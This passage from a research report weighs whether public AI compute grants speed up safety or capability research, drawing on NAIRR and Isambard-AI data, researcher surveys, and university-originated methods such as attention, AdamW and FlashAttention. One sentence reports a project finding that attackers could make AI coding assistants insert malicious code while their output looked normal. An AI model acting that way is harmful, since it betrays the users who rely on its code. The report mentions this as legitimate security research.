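The true figure could be higher, since only 16.5% of the papers reported how many GPUs they used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number with what the first author told them. The author remembered using more GPUs than the published number in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some of the difference came from experiments left out of the papers.

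### What runs on public machines

Much of the work on public AI machines uses AI to study other subjects and is neither safety nor capability research. It often appears in medical or scientific journals, which a count of machine learning conference papers leaves out.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects. One team is training a model on 134 million pairs of images and text to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases. Another is developing software that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A third found that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while the assistants' output still looked normal. The fourth project is a national facility at Northeastern University for examining the internal computations of large language models. The fifth is a simulated environment that tests how well AI systems can untie and transform knots.

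Two of those projects are applied science, two are at least close to safety research, and the knot simulator is a benchmark, which counts as capability research in this report. NSF chose the five from more than 600 teams to show the programme's range and benefits, so we can't infer from them what share of NAIRR's compute goes to safety.

The British evidence is similar. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* mentions work on dementia, dairy farming, financial forecasting and frontier AI safety. Almost 60 earlier projects shared about 100,000 GPU-hours on the machine's first phase, according to the university's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. They included computational chemistry, medical imaging, the arts, fine-tuning language models and safety research.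 In Cambridge, ai@cam's *Annual report 2025* (2025) counts 45 projects from 20 university departments on Dawn.

The government's evaluation of AIRR, as Salmon summarises it, counts projects and universities but doesn't break them down by field. About two-fifths of users told the evaluators that access had led to an innovation or a new product or service. In a separate study for the government, the consultancy Technopolis looked at five years of publications and found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. Technopolis expects demand for compute to come from many disciplines.

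Some of the biggest allocations go to applied science by design. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, and its priorities include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technologies. The top award is 140 times the size of an entry-level grant, or about 3% of the GPU-hours Isambard-AI could deliver in a year. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* lists fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Neither list names AI safety, although a safety project might fit under fundamental research or national security. Because awards differ so much in size, the number of safety projects on a machine is a poor measure of their share of its time.

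Applied science changes how to use the proportional test. The earlier formula assumed that all compute outside safety went to capabilities. Suppose instead that a fraction *s* of the new compute goes to safety, *c* to capabilities and the rest to applied science. Safety research then grows faster than capability research when *s*/*S* > *c*/*C*, which rearranges to

*s*/(*s* + *c*) > *S*/(*S* + *C*).

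A funder should therefore compare the worldwide share with safety's share of the programme's AI research, leaving out applied projects. If 60% of new compute went to applied science, 36% to capabilities and 4% to safety, safety would have 10% of the AI research. The programme would pass a 5% threshold even though only 4% of its total compute went to safety. It would also advance both capabilities and safety less than its size suggests, because only 40% of its compute would go to AI research.

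Treating applied science as neutral is a reasonable first approximation. A team that trains a large model to recognise pests may learn something about training large models in general, but most of what it learns is likely to be about pests.

### How many researchers are short of chips

Extra compute changes research only if researchers can use it. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of American AI researchers done for CSET in mid-2022. From a list of about 31,000 people, most of whom had published at leading conferences or in leading journals, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities.

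Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same about large amounts of compute. About half said they would first have hired researchers, programmers or engineers if the budget of their current project had doubled. Roughly a fifth would first have bought compute, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data.

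Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This suggests that academics would use extra chips mostly to expand the kinds of project they already do, with more training runs or larger models, and less often to start projects they had ruled out. One respondent chose topics that needed little compute and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas."

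Respondents who already used the most compute were the most eager for more, and heavy users at universities were the most worried about future access. They may have chosen topics that need a lot of compute in the first place. Either way, Gelles and colleagues expected them to be the most motivated to take up a public offer of compute. CSET warned in its summary of the survey that providing compute on a large scale could widen existing inequalities in who uses it.

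The marginal safety share therefore depends most on the heavy users of compute, and their safety share could be well below that of the whole field. A typical interpretability project on a small open model needs few chips, while a project comparing ways to pre-train a language model can use as many as are available. But some safety researchers are heavy users too, because interpretability work on the largest open models needs several powerful GPUs just to load the model.

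The 2022 survey predates ChatGPT and the period when foundation models came to make up over a third of the papers at leading conferences. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that work on such models was already short of compute, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority has almost certainly grown since. Talent could still limit most groups more than compute does, but a survey this old can't establish that.

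### What changes as compute grows

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied who gained when AI research began to need GPUs. They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, and treated 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won a major image-recognition contest that year. They estimated how many papers each group of institutions would have published at ten AI conferences without the change. They based the estimate on 47 conferences in other areas of computer science, weighted to match the AI conferences' earlier trends.

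Large technology firms published about 44 more papers per conference each year than the estimate, and the world's top 50 universities about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer. The lower-ranked universities also worked on different topics. Their abstracts focused more on older methods that run on ordinary processors, and on the amount of computation required.

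A second analysis tried to link these changes to compute directly. It was a fixed-effects regression, which compares each conference with itself over time, so that lasting differences between conferences can't affect the result. Ahmed and Wahed asked whether each group published more papers at AI conferences after 2012 in years when the best-known AI models used more compute. A rise of one standard deviation in that compute went with 29 more papers per conference for firms and 4 more for the top 50 universities. For universities ranked below 100, it went with about 4 fewer. (For those ranked 51 to 100, the paper's text reports a gain but its table shows a negative coefficient.)

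These estimates don't show what happens when a university gets more chips. The compute variable has one value a year for the whole field, estimated from famous models such as AlphaGo, and doesn't measure how much compute any university had. The 2019 value is about 85% of the sum of all 20 yearly values, so the regression nearly amounts to comparing 2019 with all the earlier years. Many other things had also changed by 2019, including salaries, datasets and the number of companies that wanted to publish.

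*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared research topics by counting words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021. Where those words became 10% more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. The paper also examined 650 notable models and found that universities produced around 65% of the most compute-intensive ones in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s.

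Meanwhile, academics took up models that companies had released, most clearly BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. By 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, around 3% of the total, studied or used BERT or closely related models. Some of this work was early interpretability research, in which researchers tried to work out what BERT had learned.

Besiroglu and colleagues expect academics to keep moving towards work that needs less compute and towards models that companies have already trained. If a shortage of chips pushed academics towards studying finished models, more chips might draw some of them back to training their own. Safety research would then get a smaller share of the added compute than it gets of academic compute now, because studying a finished model is more likely to be safety research than training a new one.

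That argument is plausible but incomplete. The academic share of a subfield can fall because companies arrive, even if no academic leaves. Words in abstracts are also a weak measure of compute. More chips would let academics study larger existing models as well as train new ones. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public programmes to favour interpretability, safety and security, which they expected companies to neglect.

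The most recent study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), examined 13,921 papers from three language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that named both the type and number of GPUs, it measured computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by each one's top speed. Median computing power rose almost fourteenfold in five years, mainly because researchers got newer chips and used three to eight of them instead of one or two. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine or more.

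In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the computing capacity but 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for year, conference, topic and team size, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. On another measure of citations, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been chance. Hao and colleagues found that papers accepted at ICLR had used more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two groups' compute use overlapped almost completely.

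Chen and colleagues' results suggest that compute is a poor guide to which individual papers will matter, but they don't show that extra compute hardly speeds up research. A citation percentile ranks papers against each other, so if every group got ten times as many chips, the average percentile couldn't rise even if the whole field moved twice as fast. The study also measured the hardware each team reported, not how long it ran, so an afternoon on eight GPUs counts the same as three months on them.

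Their breakdown by topic is more useful for estimating what share of additional compute would go to safety. Papers on AI agents, code models and language modelling reported the most powerful hardware, while those on grammar and sentiment analysis needed much less. If new chips go where researchers already use the most, a large share will go to work on agents and code, which are among the abilities that frontier labs most want to improve.

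### Why these correlations don't measure the effect of access

A funder can't learn from any of these studies what another thousand chips would cause. Strong research groups attract grants, good students and industry partners, and they also get more compute. Their papers would probably have done better than average even with ordinary hardware. Causation can also run the other way, because a group that publishes an influential paper finds it easier to get chips for the next one. And people who want to train large models look for chips, so the link between chips and large models partly reflects what they wanted to do anyway.

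Project descriptions don't show what extra research a compute grant makes possible, because compute is interchangeable. Suppose a group wins 10,000 hours for an interpretability project that it would otherwise have run on its own GPUs. The grant is recorded as supporting safety, but its actual effect is to free those GPUs for whatever the group does next. Salmon's summary of the Technopolis survey suggests this could be common. Almost half of British compute users work on local or private clusters, and national facilities meet just under a third of academic use.

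A lottery would deal with most of these problems. A programme could choose winners at random from the applicants who meet a quality bar, then track the research of both winners and losers for two or three years, whatever projects they had named on their applications. The two groups would be alike on average, so any later difference in their research would come from the grant. If the winners used 100 more units of compute on AI research than the losers, and 7 of those were for safety, the marginal safety share of the AI research would be 7%.

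The lottery would have to be large. Suppose 800 groups enter and half of them win. Each loser publishes three papers in two years, each winner publishes four, and 8% of all the papers are about safety. The winners publish 400 more papers than the losers, including 32 more on safety. But the difference in safety papers would have a standard error of about 15, so the 95% confidence interval for the safety share of the extra papers would run from roughly 1% to 15%. The 400 winners would be about as numerous as all the university projects in the AIRR evaluation. Several rounds, or a joint study with NAIRR, would narrow the interval.

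A programme that ranks its applicants could instead compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be very similar except that only the first group got chips. This design suits the question well because an expansion would support the projects just below the cut-off. Before following up with any applicants, a funder could count how many of those rejected applications are about safety. That would be an easy first estimate, though it would miss any work that groups moved from their own machines.

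Both designs need more good applicants than places. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. AIRR as a whole had enough capacity at the time of the evaluation, so the shortage may be recent or limited to particular calls.

When places get access to compute at different times, researchers can compare the early places with the later ones. If NSF's work on state and regional hubs leads to new sites, researchers could make this comparison as long as NSF staggers the opening dates and doesn't base them on which regions are already growing fastest. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises designing evaluations to detect different effects on different groups, and deciding early what baseline data to collect. For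 a compute programme, that would mean recording what applicants were working on, and whose chips they were using, before anyone won a grant.

### A range for the marginal safety share

Until someone runs such a study, a reasonable range for safety's share of the AI research compute in a general programme is 3% to 12%. The upper end comes from the field's recent growth, about 11% of which was safety papers. That growth reflects new interests, people and money as well as chips, so it would be optimistic to expect a higher share from compute alone. The lower end takes the stricter 5.6% share for 2026, which excludes alignment training and adversarial robustness, and assumes that a safety paper uses half as much compute as another paper. If the test uses this strict definition for the programme, it should also use it for the worldwide share.

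The range is lower as a share of all the compute in a programme. If half the new chips go to applied science, which is a guess, between 1.5% and 6% of all the new chips would be used for safety research.

Within the 3% to 12% range, safety's share of additional compute is more likely to be below the 8.3% average for 2026 papers than above it. The researchers who most want more chips are already heavy users, the topics with the most powerful hardware are mostly capability topics, and the large British calls don't list safety as a priority. The rapid rise in safety research pushes the share up, and may bring it to the average within a year or two. A best guess for now is about 6%, based on counts of papers and an assumption about compute per paper rather than records of GPU-hours.

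## What universities have contributed to frontier AI since 2012

Most of the AI research that academics do with new chips will probably be capability research, but it will bring dangerous AI closer mainly if frontier labs use the results. Universities can contribute to frontier AI by training leading models, inventing methods that companies copy, or building benchmarks and software that companies rely on. Since 2012 they have almost stopped training leading models, but they still invent methods that end up in those models and build many of the tools that people use to test and run them.

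Companies say little about how they build closed models, so the best evidence of adoption comes from open ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Both were released in 2024 and were then among the strongest models anyone could download.

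### From AlexNet to one model in 95

In 2012 a university could still train the best model in its field on consumer hardware. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it for five to six days on 1.2 million labelled pictures from ImageNet, a dataset that academics had started at Princeton and continued at Stanford. The network had 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), too many to fit on one graphics card, so they split it across two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

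In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the Toronto entry's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Networks of this type had existed since the 1980s, and the Toronto group showed how well a large one worked when GPUs made it practical to train. The group also relied on two techniques. The first was to have each artificial neuron pass positive signals through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, which made learning several times faster than with the older, S-shaped response. The second, called dropout, switched off a random half of the neurons in the largest layers at each training step to keep the network from memorising the pictures.

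Industry gained the three researchers as well as their method. Google bought their small start-up in 2013, and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

Universities now train hardly any leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, a university alone made one, and other organisations made two. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua had 26 notable models each and Carnegie Mellon had 25, compared with 191 for Google. The figures come from a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical significance and citations, so they don't cover every model, but a more complete list would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

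### Attention and the Transformer

Before 2014, a typical neural translation system compressed a whole sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck. Cho and Bengio worked at the University of Montreal and Bahdanau at Jacobs University Bremen.

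Their model keeps a separate list of numbers, *h*ⱼ, for each word *j* of the source sentence. Before it writes word *i* of the translation, a small network gives every source word a relevance score, based on *h*ⱼ and on what the model has written so far. The model turns the scores into weights *α*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ.

It then uses *c*ᵢ to choose the next word. This method is called attention. The model learns which source words matter for each choice by training on pairs of translated sentences, without anyone marking which French word matches which English one.

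On English-to-French translation, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations. Longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, a conventional system, scored 33.3, but on sentences containing only words in the neural model's vocabulary, the attention model scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6. The older neural design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best attention model maintained its quality even beyond 50 words. Each model took about five days to train.

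Three years later, a team at Google kept attention and threw out most of the rest. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle because each step has to wait for the one before. In a Transformer, every word attends to every other word in one go:

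attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*.

The rows of *Q* represent the kind of information each word needs, the rows of *K* the kind it has, and the rows of *V* the content it passes on. *d* is the length of each row of *K*, and softmax turns scores into weights. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast. The larger of the two main models trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the previous best English-to-German result by more than 2 BLEU points.

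"Attention Is All You Need" lists a University of Toronto affiliation for one of its eight authors, Aidan Gomez, but he did the work at Google, so the Transformer can hardly be called a university invention. It still draws on a lot of university work. The paper cites the Montreal paper for attention and uses dropout, the Adam optimiser, byte-pair encoding and layer normalisation, all of which came entirely or mostly from universities.

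### Optimisers, tokens and normalisation

Training a network means repeatedly nudging each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error. The gradient gives that direction, but not how far to go. Diederik Kingma at the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba at Toronto published Adam in 2014 to set the step separately for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average *m* of the parameter's recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the earliest steps, it moves the parameter by

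−*η* × *m*/(√*v* + *ε*),

where *η* is the overall learning rate and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are small but consistent still moves at a useful speed, and one whose gradients keep changing sign moves slowly.

Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg found a flaw in how people combined Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step to keep a model from fitting noise. People usually added the shrinkage to the gradient, so Adam divided it by √*v*, and the parameters with the largest gradients shrank the least. Their version, AdamW (2017), applies the shrinkage separately. It changes about one line of code, and Barnett's catalogue lists both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as using it.

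Both models also use byte-pair encoding, which Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at the University of Edinburgh adapted for translation in 2015. Bahdanau and colleagues had given their model a vocabulary of the 30,000 most common words in each language and replaced all other words with an "unknown" marker. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the designer wants. Common words end up as one symbol and rare words are split into more common pieces, so the model can process almost any text.

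Normalisation keeps the signals inside a deep network from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. Layer normalisation, from a Toronto group that included Hinton, subtracts the average from a layer's signals and divides by their spread. Biao Zhang and Sennrich showed in 2019 that the subtraction was mostly unnecessary. Their RMSNorm, also from Edinburgh, only divides each signal by the root mean square √((1/*n*) Σ *x*ⱼ²). In their tests it worked about as well as layer normalisation and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Barnett lists it among the innovations in Llama 3.

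### Image generation

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. One network, the generator *G*, makes a picture from random numbers *z*. Another, the discriminator *D*, estimates the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the average of

log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))),

where *x* is a real photograph, and adjusts the generator to decrease it. If all goes well, the fakes improve until the discriminator can't tell them from photographs. Often it doesn't go well, and the generator gets stuck making a few kinds of picture that happen to fool its opponent. Nvidia and others used GANs to make convincing faces, but by 2022 the leading image generators had moved to a different method.

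That method, diffusion, also came from universities. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed it in 2015, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley got high-quality pictures out of it in 2020. They mixed a training picture *x*₀ with random noise *ε* in varying proportions,

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) *ε*,

and trained a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. This is much more stable than a contest between two networks, since the network only has to get better at one well-defined prediction. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, both from 2022, are diffusion models.

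The research in the 2020 Berkeley paper ran on processors that Google made available to researchers for free under a compute scheme. It is an unusually direct example of donated academic compute leading to a method that frontier labs adopted.

Diffusion on full-size pictures takes a lot of computing. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Heidelberg University, one of whom also worked at the company Runway, compressed the pictures before running diffusion on them. In Stable Diffusion, this reduces a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. The researchers trained the compressor partly with a GAN-style discriminator, so the new method uses part of the older one. The company Stability AI provided the computing for the first version of Stable Diffusion, which still took about 150,000 GPU-hours, or 15 times an entry-level British grant.

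Later that year, William Peebles of Berkeley, then an intern at Meta, and Saining Xie of New York University replaced the network inside a diffusion model with a Transformer. Peebles later helped lead Sora, OpenAI's 2024 video generator, which OpenAI described as a diffusion Transformer.

### Getting more from each chip

Some of the most useful university work doesn't change what a model computes. Standard attention fills in a table with a score for every pair of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads). For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up about 134 megabytes, and a large model makes many such tables in each layer. A GPU has plenty of main memory, but moving data in and out of it is slow compared with doing arithmetic. The GPU also has much faster memory right next to its processors, but that memory is far too small for the table.

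FlashAttention (2022), by Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo, works through the text in blocks small enough for the fast memory, so it never writes out the whole table. It keeps a running maximum and a running total so that, apart from rounding, the result is the same as if it had used all the scores at once. When the scores are needed again during training, it recomputes them, which is faster than fetching them. In the original tests, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a widely used implementation. PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, added FlashAttention in 2023, and Barnett lists it for Llama 3.

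Large AI companies can also use methods designed for people with few chips. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021), by researchers from the University of California, Merced, and Microsoft, moved part of a model's data and some of the training work from the GPU to the computer's ordinary processor. This let a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, train a model with 10 billion parameters, compared with 1.4 billion using PyTorch alone. Ren and colleagues wanted to make large models accessible to a data scientist with one GPU, but their method is also among the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

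### Reasoning, agents and long texts

Since 2022, much of the progress has come from teaching models to reason and act after their initial training. University researchers have often done this work with companies. ReAct (2022), from Princeton and Google, had a language model write down its reasoning, take an action such as a web search, and read the result before the next step. Most AI agents now run on some version of that loop, although the pattern is so simple that its origin in any particular product is hard to trace.

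University involvement is easier to trace in group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO (2024), which DeepSeek developed with a team that included student interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. GRPO saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need the second large network that the usual method uses to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025.

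Transformers need a lot of computation for long texts because they compare pairs of tokens, and doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed gated delta networks (2024), which read a text in order and store it in a memory of fixed size. At each step, the network checks what the memory already holds for the new token, corrects the difference, and lets old material fade. Alibaba used this design for about three-quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, and used it again in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. University researchers working with a chip company were therefore still changing the core design of major open models this year.

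### Benchmarks and serving software

Benchmarks have influenced frontier models since ImageNet, mostly by giving developers a common target. In 2020, a Berkeley-led group published MMLU, a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Three years later, OpenAI put GPT-4's MMLU score near the front of the model's technical report. SWE-bench (2023), from Princeton and the University of Chicago, has 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. The best model in the original paper solved about 2% of them. OpenAI released a cleaned-up subset in 2024, and frontier labs began quoting their scores on it when they launched new models.

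A benchmark like SWE-bench can help train models as well as measure them. A program checks the answers, so developers can build thousands of similar tasks and use them for training. In 2025, the Princeton group behind SWE-bench and colleagues at Stanford did this with SWE-smith, which produced 50,000 training problems from 128 projects.

University software has probably had its largest effect on the cost of running models. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token so far. Older software reserved a single block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest possible answer, and as little as a fifth of it was used. vLLM (2023), from Berkeley with co-authors at Stanford and UC San Diego, allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, much as an operating system does. It served two to four times as many requests on the same hardware as the best earlier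 systems. SGLang, from an overlapping group of researchers, reuses stored results when many requests begin with the same text.

DeepSeek recommends SGLang for running DeepSeek-V3 and also lists vLLM, and xAI tells people to run the open version of Grok 2 with SGLang. Much less is public about the software that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for their own services, so the clearest beneficiaries of SGLang and vLLM are companies and individuals who run open models.

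### The university share of Barnett's catalogue

Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so Barnett's catalogue is valuable. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, went through the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they were based on. The catalogue covers pre-training and includes innovations that the developers used or cited as the inspiration for something they used. This avoids a common problem with citation counts, which rise when other researchers discuss a paper, whether or not anyone builds with it.

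The appendix labels seven of the 36 innovations "academic" and the other 29 "industry", but some of the industry entries came from mixed teams. The Transformer had an author affiliated with Toronto, Gomez, and ZeRO-Offload had authors at Merced. Adding these two brings the number of innovations with a university author to at least nine, a quarter of the catalogue. This total is this report's own count, as Barnett doesn't give one. The full number is somewhat higher, because other industry entries also had university authors. For example, researchers at the University of Washington helped invent LLM.int8(), a way to run models with less precise numbers.

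The university share has probably fallen. Three of the four entries from before 2018 are academic, compared with four of the 32 since then. The decline looks steeper than it was because there are so few early entries and because companies tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. Still, a decline fits with everything else known about the shift of AI research to companies.

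One of the seven, the entry for warp specialisation, is some evidence against the earlier assumption that applied science is neutral. Warp specialisation gives different groups of threads on a GPU different jobs, so that some can fetch data while others calculate. The entry is a 2014 Stanford paper that applied this existing technique in a compiler for simulating the chemistry of combustion. Ten years later, DeepSeek used the technique to train DeepSeek-V3. A single case doesn't overturn the assumption, but it shows that software techniques that make GPUs more efficient for chemistry can also make them more efficient for AI.

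Another count, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), compares how widely different companies' innovations were adopted, so it can't be used to estimate the universities' share. It covers the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Innovations from Google had 55 adoptions, those from OpenAI 19 and those from Meta 13. The count leaves out any innovation whose authors were all at universities, including Adam, and credits work with both university and company affiliations to the company. Layer normalisation counts as Google's because Hinton worked there part-time, although his two co-authors were only at Toronto.

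Cottier and colleagues also warn that the choice of innovations and of who originated each one is somewhat arbitrary. Any such count depends on judgments about when each idea began. They excluded weight decay, for example, because its history goes back to statistical methods from long before deep learning.

### How much the university methods are worth

Counting also gives a small tweak the same weight as the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms had cut the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The MIT-led group trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

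Most innovations saved little compute. Better normalisation and better optimisers each saved less than a factor of two, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes tested gave a 7.9-fold saving together, rather than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models and adding some estimates from other papers. Switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads one word at a time, contributed a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling laws, DeepMind's finding that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two advances make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The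 other advances they included, such as optimisers and normalisation, contributed a combined factor of about 2.6.

Companies produced both of the big advances, so on this evidence the university entries in Barnett's catalogue should carry much less weight than their number suggests, though this conclusion is tentative.

The Transformer's factor of 352 includes whatever attention contributed, and researchers at universities in Montreal and Bremen developed attention. The method also counts arithmetic operations, so it leaves out the gains from FlashAttention and vLLM, which help a chip do the same work in less time. The factor is also an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

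The experiments show why an idea from a small lab can be worth more to a big one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach the highest level tested, where the gap was still widening. Someone who tests a new architecture on four GPUs may therefore see only a fraction of what it would save a frontier lab. Most of the other innovations tested, however, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

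### The compute behind the innovations

Barnett estimated the compute for each innovation by adding up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Some figures came from the papers' authors. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed only short tests, though sometimes on a lot of hardware.

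For the rest, the compute used in the published experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

Barnett concluded that limiting compute probably wouldn't, by itself, slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half of the innovations studied could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of what an entry-level British grant could provide at full speed.

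The table compares the seven academic entries with the 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP that CSET estimated for the NAIRR pilot's early allocations.

| Innovation | Main universities | FLOP in published experiments | Fraction of NAIRR pilot allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation (2014 paper) | Stanford | negligible | negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Edinburgh | 9.0 × 10^18 | 1/360,000 |
| AdamW (2017) | Freiburg | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1/180,000 |
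| RMSNorm (2019) | Edinburgh, Zurich | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1/23,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Stanford, Buffalo | 6.2 × 10^20 | 1/5,100 |
| Context parallelism (2023) | Berkeley | 9.7 × 10^20 | 1/3,300 |
| Finishing training on high-quality data (2024) | Washington and others | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1/26 |

FlashAttention's published experiments would take about 230 GPU-hours on H100s at full speed, but training rarely gets close to that. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 580 GPU-hours, or one two-thousandth of the pilot's allocation. An entry-level British grant would cover them 17 times over.

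These figures understate the compute the researchers used because they omit failed runs and early experiments that never reached the papers. They also omit the earlier work each paper built on and the later tests showing that a method still worked in much larger models. Even if FlashAttention took ten times its published compute, it would still fit within one entry-level grant. But this doesn't show that a grant of that size would produce a comparable advance, because the catalogue contains only successes, and thousands of papers with similar budgets changed nothing at the frontier labs.

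The two most recent university entries needed far more compute than the others. Berkeley's context parallelism, which splits a very long text across many chips, used hardware as fast as about 400 H100s. The work on high-quality data, whose large team also included people at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute, used 200 times as much compute as FlashAttention. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that use negligible compute, 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips is nearly a fifth of Isambard-AI's total, and 10^24 FLOP is almost a third of the compute CSET counted in the NAIRR pilot's early allocations.

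Academics made most of their past contributions with chips they already had, so the record is weak evidence that more chips would have led to more contributions. Extra compute is more likely to matter for expensive work like that of 2023 and 2024, which few universities can now do without a company's help, though a large public programme could let more of them try.

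## Whether companies would have made the same advances anyway

University inventions end up in frontier models, but companies might have found many of them soon afterwards. Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner an advance arrives than it would have without the extra academic compute. If a university publishes a training method in March and a company would have found it in September, companies get the method six months sooner, and the university's paper makes little difference after that.

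In the timing measure, *a* should therefore include only how much earlier universities make an advance than the next discoverer would. The same applies to *b*, although companies have less reason to develop safety methods themselves if those methods don't help them sell anything.

### How long a head start lasts

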